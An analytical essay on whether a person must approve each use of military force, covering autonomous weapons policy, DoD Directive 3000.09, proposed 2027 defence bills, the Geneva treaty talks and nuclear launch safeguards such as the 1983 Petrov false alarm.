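Attacks on a power grid are hard to classify because outsiders may not know what an attack did, even afterward. When US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, much of Caracas lost power. Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) quoted President Trump's remark that the lights went off "due to a certain expertise we have", and former officials saw signs of a military cyber operation. But the news site CyberScoop noted that neither the Pentagon nor US Cyber Command had confirmed it. Brumfield's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* cited videos and photographs showing serious physical damage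 to at least three substations. If hackers only opened switches, engineers could close them again, but a wrecked substation takes far longer to restore.

Attackers hit more than 30 renewable energy sites in Poland in late December 2025, damaging firmware (the software built into equipment) and wiping controllers, according to Digital Watch's *CERT Polska reports coordinated cyber sabotage targeting Poland’s energy infrastructure*. This damage was easy to overlook because electricity generation and heat supply continued, so someone who judged the attack only by power outages would have called it harmless.

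People can remove mines only slowly, and they can't undo the injuries mines cause. China's *Working paper* (2025) listed demining support to more than 40 countries since 1998. The Department of Defense excludes mines and autonomous cyber capabilities from Directive 3000.09. Other rules may cover them, but a military that relied only on this directive would miss two of the actions in the table that are hardest to undo.

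Adding a name to a list can be a step towards killing someone, although it looks like the mildest of the seven actions. According to Wood and colleagues, who draw on press interviews with intelligence analysts, Israel's Lavender system scores people on factors such as phone calls, social-media connections and frequent changes of address, and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. Israel says a human operator must always approve the lethal action itself.

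The more mistakes the operator catches, the more that approval protects people. Suppose software adds 100 names, 10 of them wrongly, and the operator removes two of those 10. If the military then attacks everyone left on the list, it will target eight people by mistake, even though adding their names was a reversible step. In that case, the threshold should apply to nominations as well as strikes, and a person should check each name before it goes on the list.

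### Authorization in advance

A ship's crew may have no time to decide about each incoming missile. Suppose radar detects eight missiles 15 kilometres away, all flying at 300 metres per second, and the ship must fire before they come within 3 kilometres. They will cover the 12 kilometres in between in 40 seconds. An officer who considered them one at a time would have five seconds for each. (The numbers are invented, but real attacks can be just as fast.)

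So the officer decides earlier, for example by ordering automatic fire in the northern sector against objects that fly as low and as fast as an anti-ship missile. The system then fires at anything that fits that description until someone switches it off. That one order could cover eight engagements or none, and the officer doesn't know how many when giving it.

Under the Department of Defense's directive, a weapon in this mode is autonomous even when an officer is watching. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general class of targets, such as "anything low and fast from the north".

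The 2023 directive keeps the exception for supervised defences of this kind. They need no senior review if they fire only at equipment and protect a base or vehicle with people on it from attacks that are very fast or come in large numbers.

These conditions are a decent substitute for a decision on each target, because the target is usually a missile with nobody inside and waiting could kill the crew. The directive makes a similar exception for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels, but the argument is weaker there because the weapon is protecting equipment instead of lives.

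The officer can withdraw the order at any time, which protects anything the system has not yet fired at. Each interceptor has its own point after which it cannot be recalled, usually at launch or soon after. If the system mistakes an airliner for a missile, an alert officer might stop the second shot but not the first. American Patriot batteries made this kind of mistake in 2003, when they shot down allied aircraft.

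Advance authorization also becomes outdated. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm after a "particular formation of enemy tanks" that its aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. At 30 kilometres per hour, a tank can travel 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so each one could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres, which may also contain other tanks. The commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists, so the safest reading is that the swarm needs a new authorization.

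The directive partly addresses this by requiring weapons to complete their engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match the commander's intent. If they can't, they must stop or request more input from an operator. A ship's officer can set tight limits fairly easily for ten minutes of missile defence, but this is much harder for a swarm searching a valley where vehicles come and go.

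### China's definition

China's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon includes the point after which nobody can recall it. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) quotes a position paper that China gave the UN expert group in April 2018. The position paper lists five characteristics of such a weapon: it is lethal; it works without human intervention or control during the whole task; nobody can stop it once it has started ("impossibility for termination"); it kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets; and it learns from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations.

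In 2018, China used these five characteristics to define autonomous weapons in general. By 2022, it used them to describe only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and it proposed that countries work towards banning weapons that had all five. Acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous, but they had to remain under human control and be of a kind that "can be suspended by human beings at any time".

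The 12-minute munition shows how little this would ban. With a radio link, the munition can be stopped, so the ban would not cover it. Without a link, nobody can stop it, but the ban would cover it only if it also killed indiscriminately and kept learning new behaviour. Few armed forces would want a weapon like that, so they would lose very little by giving it up. Kania thought such a ban could be a symbol that implicitly legitimized other autonomous weapons. She also noted that on 13 April 2018, the day China's delegation called for a ban limited to use, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

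The 2022 version also leaves some weapons neither acceptable nor unacceptable. A munition without a link that attacks only tanks stays out of the unacceptable category because it discriminates between targets, but it doesn't qualify as acceptable because nobody can suspend it. Read literally, "at any time" would exclude even the version with a link from the acceptable category, because nobody can stop it in its last 60 seconds.

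The termination mark is still useful, because engineers can test it by sending an abort command and seeing what the weapon does. But a weapon can be acceptable even if nobody can recall it, as with an artillery shell. For "fire and forget" missiles, the Department of Defense relies on tactics and procedures to make it likely that only the chosen targets are in view when the missile's sensor switches on. People must finish judging the target before they fire a weapon they cannot recall.

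### Treating the software as part of the weapon

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, required the US defense secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS proposed that the updated directive classify software as an autonomous weapon system if, once active, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it sits inside a munition or is "running as the software that commands one". CSIS argues that the important decision no longer happens in the drone. A Ukrainian or Russian team may need three to six people to hit one target with one small drone, and CSIS expects software to take over much of that work, including choosing the target.

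The proposal works well for software that finds the truck from the earlier example, picks a drone and orders it to attack. An official who looked only at the drone might wrongly call it semi-autonomous because it attacks only what it is told to attack. The directive already requires an operator to select the target and defines an operator as a person. But the directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so a developer could argue that it does not cover the software, an argument the new definition would rule out.

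The proposed definition works less well for the commander with ninety seconds and a list of seven targets. The software recommends a target and a person approves it, so the software does not meet the definition. Yet CSIS also writes that under this definition the directive would cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would include the software behind the list, and perhaps a translation program that misread an intercepted call. The definition and CSIS's explanation of it conflict, so whoever drafts the rule would have to choose between them.

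If the software is the weapon, activating the weapon means starting the software, possibly days before a strike. A person would therefore have to authorize it earlier than under a rule about firing. But that authorization might cover every target the software later chose. An order for automatic fire on a ship works the same way, but it is reasonable because it covers a small area for a short time, and the software's authorization might have neither limit. The earlier threshold therefore protects people only if a person must still authorize the strike itself. CSIS does not propose keeping that later requirement. It wants the United States to build and test such systems faster because Russia already uses them.

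Wood and colleagues give a reason to keep the categories apart. With software that recommends targets, the main danger is that people let it judge for them or accept a suggestion because of how the screen presents it. With an autonomous weapon, the danger is more often that the machine is unreliable. A firing-range test can show whether a drone hits the right vehicle, but not whether a tired officer will question a list of recommended targets. Software that recommends targets therefore needs its own rules and tests, however it is categorized.

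Just Security also favors clarifying the existing definitions over replacing them, but with an update that specifies where AI that plans and carries out several steps belongs. The House committee's plan to cover mission planning has a practical advantage because it could include target lists without classifying them as weapons. Israel has played down its target-recommendation software by comparing it to a glorified Excel sheet, and if a rule applied only to weapons, that comparison could be used to argue that the software is exempt.

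## Checking what law and military policy require

No treaty in force states that a person must approve each attack with a conventional weapon, and US policy doesn't require it either. Governments have accepted duties for the people who plan and decide on attacks, and the Pentagon also requires some weapons to pass reviews before troops may use them. Most of the stricter language in the debate comes from proposals.

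### Article 57 and the people it binds

The main treaty rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which governments added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose weapons and tactics that keep harm to civilians as low as feasible. They may not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Another clause requires an attack to stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

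More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, China and Russia. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but they are still bound by customary law, meaning practices that states follow because they regard them as obligatory. The United States accepts that customary law includes a duty to take feasible precautions, though it does not treat every clause of the protocol as customary.

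The words "plan or decide" cover more people than the one who gives the final approval. In The Cove's ninety-second case, the allied analysts who studied the target for sixteen hours were planning an attack, so the duty to verify applied to them as well as to the commander. The commander may rely on their work if that is reasonable. How much more the commander must check depends on what is "feasible", which states generally take to mean practically possible in the circumstances at the time. If the drone footage behind a recommendation is one click away and nobody is under fire, a commander who doesn't look at it will struggle to defend that choice. A ship's officer with 40 seconds to stop eight missiles can check much less.

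Lawyers broadly agree that these duties fall on people. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* states that the rules on attacks bind persons, not weapons, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has argued much the same. Lawyers disagree about whether a person must verify each target shortly before the weapon hits it or may verify a whole set of targets earlier.

What the law requires depends heavily on what counts as one attack. The protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". If every missile strike is a separate attack, someone must verify every target, and a munition that selects a radar to strike after launch has hit a target nobody verified. The campaign group Article 36 defended a similar reading. It worried that if lawyers expanded a single "attack" to cover a whole operation, commanders would make fewer and vaguer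 legal judgments.

The other side can point out that commanders have long tended to treat an artillery barrage or a bombing raid on a factory complex as one attack, even though each involves many explosions. A commander who orders a munition to hit "any radar in this valley for the next two hours" could claim that this, too, is one attack. Verification would mean checking that the valley has no civilian radars, choosing a munition that responds only to military signals, and setting the time limit.

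The treaty's wording does not settle which reading is correct, but even under the second, the commander's check is valid only while the facts it relied on stay true. They could plausibly stay true for two hours in one valley. If the order is to hit any radar in a province for a month, nobody can verify today what will be there in the third week. So even if Article 57 does not require approval of each engagement, it restricts how far ahead and how widely a person can authorize attacks.

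The protocol does not specify who has the duty to call off an attack. When Britain ratified it, it declared that the duty extends only to people with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend. Under that reading, nobody breaks the rule if a munition without a radio link flies on towards a school bus. This seems to give militaries a reason to buy weapons they cannot recall. The duty to choose weapons that limit civilian harm weakens that incentive, because planners who could have done the job with a recallable munition would have to explain why they didn't.

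Judging in advance whether harm would be excessive is harder still. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but the protocol contains no formula for weighing civilian deaths against destroyed rocket launchers, so somebody has to judge whether three deaths would be too many for a particular launcher on a particular day. A commander can make part of that judgment beforehand by ordering the weapon not to fire if it detects anyone within 100 metres, but the order will cover only the situations the commander foresaw.

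Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. A loitering munition clearly needs such a review. State practice is less settled for software that compiles target lists, although the software may have more influence than the munition on who is killed.

### What the US directive requires

The 25 January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the most detailed public policy on the subject. Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment".

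That sentence does not require a human in the loop. It is a rule about design, so a weapon can comply even if its operator exercises very little judgment when using it. It includes commanders as well as operators, so the relevant judgment may be the decision to deploy the weapon. The judgment concerns "the use of force", which is broader than each engagement. And the department does not define "appropriate". In a primer for Congress, the Congressional Research Service explained that the standard means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it.

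The directive's definitions also suggest that a person need not approve every engagement. It defines autonomous weapon systems as needing no further action by an operator once activated, and it sets up a procedure for approving these systems instead of banning them.

The department also lets a semi-autonomous weapon find and identify possible targets by itself, draw the operator's attention to them, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and steer to impact. The operator must still decide which targets to engage.

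The two definitions can overlap, because the autonomous category depends on what a weapon *can* do and the semi-autonomous category on what its makers or users *intend*. A drone might carry software able to choose targets while the military intends to use it only against targets an operator has picked. It would then seem to fit both definitions. The directive's flow chart goes by intention, exempting a weapon from the senior review if the military intends to use it only in semi-autonomous ways. Commanders in the field may not later use or modify the drone to work autonomously without approval, but this safeguard depends on people keeping a function switched off even when it might be useful.

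#### The senior review

Suppose a company offers the US Army a munition that circles over a valley and dives on any radar matching its library of signals. The munition needs approval from senior officials twice because it fits none of the exemptions. It is not semi-autonomous, because the operator has chosen a class of target rather than a particular radar. It does not defend a base, a vehicle or a ship. It also explodes, so it does not qualify for the exemption for weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as jammers.

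Before formal development, the reviewers are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer. They check seven things:

- The design allows appropriate human judgment in the way the Army plans to use the munition.
- The munition will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for more input.
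- The design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and objects that are not targets.
- The design keeps failures, and the harm from them, to a minimum.
- There are plans for testing it under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to fool it.
- There are plans for following the department's ethical principles on AI.
- Lawyers have done a preliminary review.

In the review before the Army can field the munition, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the research official, and the reviewers look for results instead of plans. Tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram the munition quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators need training on what the munition's autonomy can and cannot do. Somebody must also be monitoring for changes in the surroundings, the data or the way troops use the munition that could make it fail.

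After these steps, a commander can launch the munition at "any radar in this valley for the next two hours" without anyone approving the specific radar it hits. The senior officials have approved a type of weapon and a way of using it, but they have not authorized a strike, and the directive does not require them to.

The approval can lapse. If the Army wants the same munition to attack trucks, the new set of targets probably differs "substantially" from the old one, and the munition has to go through both reviews again. A substantial change in its algorithms also requires both reviews. Developers may update an AI model every few weeks, so the number of new reviews depends heavily on how officials interpret "substantially." A working group of officials advises on whether a weapon needs review, but the department has not published a measure of how much change requires a new review.

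#### Exemptions, people as targets and the waiver

When officials decide that a weapon is exempt from the full review, they must document their reasons before development and again before fielding, which gives auditors a record to check. The exemptions for supervised defences cover only weapons that fire at equipment, so a base-defence gun that targeted people would need the full review.

However, the directive does not forbid autonomous weapons that select human beings as targets. The department lets three senior officials approve such a weapon, as it does for the radar munition.

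The 2023 version also lacks the 2012 rule against semi-autonomous weapons choosing new targets after losing their radio link. Its definitions partly replace that rule, because a drone intended to choose targets after losing contact is an autonomous weapon and needs review. But the restriction now depends on how a weapon is classified, whereas the 2012 version prohibited this behavior outright for semi-autonomous weapons.

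In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review if one of the reviewing officials requests it. The requirement for human judgment still applies, but without the review, nobody outside the programme has checked in advance whether the weapon allows that judgment.

According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to report waivers to the congressional defence committees, with a description of the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. LawAI's *AI Governance in the FY26 NDAA* lists this requirement among the act's most important provisions for government oversight of AI. Unlike the directive, the requirement is binding law, but it does not let the committees stop a waiver.

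### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive, and that deadline passed on 3 September. No updated directive, or news report of one, has come to light. The department may have finished the update without publishing it, or it may have missed the deadline. Until a new text appears, outside readers can check a weapon only against the 2023 version.

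Under the memorandum, the update must ensure that the AI systems the military adopts respect the chain of command, and it must fit a wider policy of speeding up the military use of AI and removing unnecessary barriers. That policy also sets terms for the companies that supply the models. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment". It requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action as needed. A weapon with a human on the loop would meet that definition. On a loose reading, so would a weapon that nobody could stop in flight, if engineers could correct the next one.

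On the other hand, the memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals", so it would be awkward to treat software as part of it. It also criticizes America's competitors for showing little regard for "appropriate human oversight". But neither passage requires a person to approve an attack. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticizes the whole memorandum, mainly over civil liberties.

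The order exposes a weakness in relying on a directive. In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected to the two armed services committees that "appropriate levels of human judgment" is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive whenever it likes, without a vote in Congress. Both points are correct. With a yearly review, a programme office could also design a weapon to meet one version of the directive and field it under another.

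#### The targeting doctrine

In June 2026, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, which guides the staff who find, nominate and assign targets. Commanders can depart from doctrine when they have good reason to. Bloomberg described a change from a person starting each action to AI starting some of them under a person's supervision. That change would not have needed an amendment to Directive 3000.09, because doctrine is separate from the directive, which regulates weapons.

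Because the doctrine is unpublished, people outside the department have had to rely on secondhand accounts, some of which exaggerate. Life.ru, a news site that receives support from a Russian ministry, ran the headline *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), which says that the Pentagon will entrust AI with choosing targets in future wars. The summary beneath it mentioned only a more important role for AI in the process.

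The phrase "AI starts the step and a person supervises" fits two arrangements, and the difference matters to anyone applying a human-authorization rule. In the first, software opens a file on a truck and an analyst decides whether to nominate it, so a person still controls the target list. In the second, the software nominates the truck and the analyst can only object, so the truck stays on the list if the analyst is too busy to review it. Determining which one the Pentagon has adopted would require the text of the doctrine or records of how staffs use it.

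### The defence bills for fiscal 2027

Nearly every year, Congress passes a defence authorization act that sets military policy and authorizes spending. The bills for fiscal 2027 contain Congress's first serious attempt to require human judgment over military AI by law.

The bills have not become law, since both chambers still have to pass the same text and the president has to sign it. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the House passed its version on 22 July by 216 to 212. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill by 18 to 9, but on 14 July the full Senate voted 50 to 46 to move towards debating it, short of the 60 votes needed. The leaders of the committees then negotiated a common text from the House bill and the Senate committee's bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal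 Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that both chambers released versions that day.

The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on autonomous weapons for shooting down small drones and on the autonomy of uncrewed ships. The provisions on human judgment described below come from the committees' June bills. Negotiators may have kept, changed or dropped these provisions, so they are evidence only of what each committee wanted.

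#### How the Senate committee spelled out human judgment

The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) has a section headed "Requirements for human oversight of use of force by the Department of Defense". According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text would require the department to ensure that personnel "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This is a little stronger than the directive, which requires only that weapons be designed to allow such judgment. Systems would also have to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

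The committee then did what the directive never has and listed what this involves. A system must:

- allow human operators to supervise it;
- include a way to intervene or end an engagement;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- give the people controlling it adequate data to monitor it;
- keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets;
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and department policy.

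Most of this list describes a human on the loop. An operator who watches a weapon choose its own targets and has a working stop button would satisfy the list without approving anything. But the list may be stricter than the directive in one respect. An operator has no obvious way to intervene after launching a munition with no radio link, yet three officials could approve such a weapon under the directive. The drafters would have to decide whether setting a time limit before launch counts as a way to end an engagement.

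The record-keeping requirement would probably help an auditor most. Today, an investigator looking into a bad strike may learn that an officer approved it but find nothing about why the software proposed it. Records of the data and logic would at least show what information the model was given. They would not show whether the officer understood that information, and the "logic" of a large AI model may be very hard to extract in readable form.

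Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported another clause, which would effectively ban applying lethal force with AI or autonomous technology "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The clause would still allow a weapon that picks its own targets if the judgment that went into using it was "appropriate", so it would not ban killer robots in the usual sense, despite the headline. The same bill would ban AI from launching nuclear weapons, which is a much firmer rule.

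The Arms Control Association traced most of the wording to a bill from the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, with substantial parts from one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026), was about human judgment in the use of force by autonomous weapons. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that he wanted the provision to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force. The Republican majority on the committee accepted the combined text, and the same defense bill urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems. The committee seems to have seen no contradiction between the provision and that goal, and there needn't be one if the limits work.

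Whether they would work depends partly on testing. The bill would write the directive's review process into law and make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that systems behave as expected against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The bill would also create a repository of records of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be very useful, because near misses are far more common than disasters and can reveal a fault before it kills someone.

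#### The House committee's wider scope

The House Armed Services Committee changed which systems the rules cover. Its text, as Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted it, would require guidelines for AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The examples include planning, target development, engagement recommendations and weaponeering (choosing a weapon to suit a target).

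Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He pointed out that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another's work. If one model does their work, those checks disappear, and it may be almost impossible to learn how the model reached its answer. Retired general Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, supported oversight but expected the hard part to be loosening the restrictions quickly enough as the software improved.

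The committees' approaches would work better together. The Senate committee specified what a system must provide for people to exercise judgment, while the House committee extended the rules to systems that shape a decision long before anyone fires. An operator who supervises a weapon and can reliably stop it is of limited help if the target came from software that no rule covered.

### The talks in Geneva

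The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

Most governments at the UN talks on autonomous weapons want a treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage, reports that more than 100 states favour new law. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year. Many supporters favour a two-part treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

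Russia has long argued that existing law is sufficient. The United States also resists binding rules and prefers voluntary ones. China supports a ban in principle, but only on weapons with all five traits in its definition.

In 2021, the ICRC proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict or explain, and those designed or used to attack human beings. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the type of target and on the time, area and scale of use, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene. A person would not have to approve every shot. For example, a munition could find and attack radars in an empty stretch of sea. But a person would have to choose any human target, which makes the proposal much stricter than US policy on attacks against people, the cases that trouble the public most.

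#### The 2023 declaration

While the talks continued, the United States promoted a voluntary alternative. It launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not.

The declaration has no legal force, but unlike Directive 3000.09, it covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Governments that endorse it agree that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses and that the military should test its systems within well-defined tasks. They also agree to train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. This commitment applies to an officer who approves a model's recommendation. The declaration doesn't specify how much training is enough, and no outside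 body checks whether a government has provided any.

#### What governments decided in November 2026

In October 2023, the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC called on governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. The convention's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, was the obvious chance to start. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that a dispute Russia raised over observers' rights disrupted the opening day.

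At the conference, which ended on 21 November, delegates agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an international instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), from The Science Diplomat, reported that experts have two years to draft the text and that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

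Accounts of the outcome differ mostly in what they compare it with. Bot Mutiny reported in its headline that the talks collapsed, which is fair if the test is whether governments got a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Ziegler (2026) described the same failure more mildly in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The Science Diplomat's word "advances" is also fair, because after more than a decade of discussion the parties have agreed to write something down. The accounts also differ over blame. The Guardian stressed Russia's objections, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the result to American and Russian opposition.

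The decision changes nothing yet for an officer planning a strike. It may not change much in two years either, because the final text also requires consensus. The Guardian noted that the convention had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, although its parties agreed a protocol in 2003 on clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

Expert drafts in the talks have used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term, "judgement", with "control", the term most campaigners prefer. Governments could reach consensus on a similar text, but they would still disagree about which contexts call for approval of each engagement.

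Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the convention, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and write a stronger rule without Russian or American consent. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty and would probably stay out of this one, so it would bind many armies but not several of those most likely to use the weapons. However, the landmine treaty did make mines less acceptable even among some states that never joined.

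### Law, policy and proposal

The table sorts the rules by their status in early December 2026. The entries for the defence bills describe the committees' June texts.

| Status | Rule | Who must follow it | What it requires | Must a person approve each engagement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law | Article 57 of Additional Protocol I | States that have joined, so not the United States, Israel or Iran | People who plan or decide on attacks must verify targets and limit civilian harm | Disputed |
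| Binding law | Customary duty of precaution | All states | Feasible precautions to protect civilians | Disputed |
| Binding law | Section 1061 of the US defence act for fiscal 2026 | The Pentagon | Reports to Congress on waivers of Directive 3000.09 | No |
| Policy | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | US armed forces | Weapons that allow appropriate human judgment, and senior review of some autonomous ones | No |
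| Policy | NSPM-11 (June 2026) | US national security agencies | An update of the directive by 3 September 2026, then yearly reviews | No |
| Policy | Revised US targeting doctrine (2026, unpublished) | Guides US commanders and their staffs | Reportedly lets AI start some steps under human supervision | Unknown |
| Policy | Political Declaration (2023) | Governments that endorse it, voluntarily | Oversight, testing, and training against automation bias | No |
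| Proposal | Senate committee's defence bill | The Pentagon, if enacted | Supervision, a way to intervene, and records of how systems select targets | No |
| Proposal | House committee's defence bill | The Pentagon, if enacted | Guidelines for AI that recommends or influences the use of force | No |
| Proposal | ICRC recommendations (2021) | States that joined a future treaty | No autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and limits on the rest | In effect yes when people are the target, otherwise no |
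| Proposal | Instrument that the Geneva conference agreed to draft | Undecided | Undecided, and possibly not binding | Undecided |

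## Nuclear weapons, where the rule is firmest

Governments that disagree about whether a person must approve each conventional strike agree much more easily about nuclear ones. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use these weapons. The other two are Israel and North Korea.

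The rule is firmest here mainly because a mistake could do so much harm. In the earlier comparison between striking now and waiting for a check, L was the loss from hitting the wrong target. For a nuclear launch, L could be millions of deaths and a war that kills many more, so even a long delay for a check is justified. Requiring a person to authorize each launch is also a small burden because the decision is so rare. An army may approve hundreds of targets a day, but no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In most nuclear states, only one leader or a very small group can authorize a launch, and they have little reason to hand that power to software.

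A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack may want an automated system that would strike back without them. The Soviet Union built one in the 1980s, called Perimeter, although by most accounts it left the last step to officers in a bunker. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experimental work suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. But if nobody can withdraw a threat, it remains in force during a false alarm.

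### Separating the warning from the launch

Nuclear forces assigned warning, authorization and launch to different people long before AI models were available to them. Warning officers report what the sensors show, and a political leader decides whether to launch. Launch crews, who normally see none of the evidence, check that the order is genuine and carry it out.

Warning staff look for confirmation from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine soon after launch. Ground radars detect the missile itself some minutes later, when it rises above their horizon. Sunlight can trigger a false alarm in a heat sensor but not in a radar. In 1960, the rising moon triggered a false alarm at an American radar in Greenland, but a satellite's heat sensor would not have registered it as a rocket engine.

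Suppose two kinds of sensor each raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both will give false alarms on the same day about once in a million days, or once in 2,700 years. But if the same faulty software processes both signals, the errors may occur together, and the second sensor adds much less protection than it seems to.

Under the two-person rule, nobody may handle or launch a nuclear weapon alone. In an American missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Many weapons also have coded locks, which the United States began fitting in the early 1960s. A locked weapon will not arm until the crew enters a code, which they have to receive from higher command.

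Keys and codes protect against unauthorized launches, but not against a launch authorized by mistake. The two-person rule doesn't apply to the US president, who can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. If the president orders a strike because of a false warning, the code will be correct and both officers will turn their keys. The only protection against such a strike is for someone to recognize in time that the warning is false.

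### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the bunker south of Moscow that controlled the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The report came at a tense time, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board.

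Petrov could not launch anything. His job was to tell his superiors what the warning meant, and he told them it was a false alarm. He wasn't sure, and later put the odds at about even. But he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, he did not fully trust the new warning system, and the ground radars did not confirm the launches. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket engines.

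Some invented numbers show why the count of five missiles mattered so much. Suppose the chance of an American attack that night was 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000. Even if the satellites were certain to detect a real attack, an alarm would be about ten times as likely to be false as real. Now suppose that 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. The alarm is then about 500 times as likely to be false as real. The software measured whether the flashes looked like launches, and Petrov also considered why anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

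The case is good evidence that a person can bring in knowledge that a warning system lacks, but weak evidence of how often people do so. People remember this alarm because it ended well, and Petrov believed that another officer on his shift would have reported an attack. His reasoning would also have failed against an enemy who opened with a few missiles, for example to destroy the Soviet command before the main attack.

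No one can show that he prevented a war, either. For war to follow, his superiors would have had to believe the warning and the country's leaders would have had to act on it, while the radars still showed no missiles. A machine programmed to wait for the radars would also have reached the right answer. Similarly, in the United States on 9 November 1979, a training scenario made a large Soviet attack appear on live warning screens. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. The history therefore supports keeping a second, independent sensor at least as strongly as it supports keeping a person involved.

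### What governments have committed to

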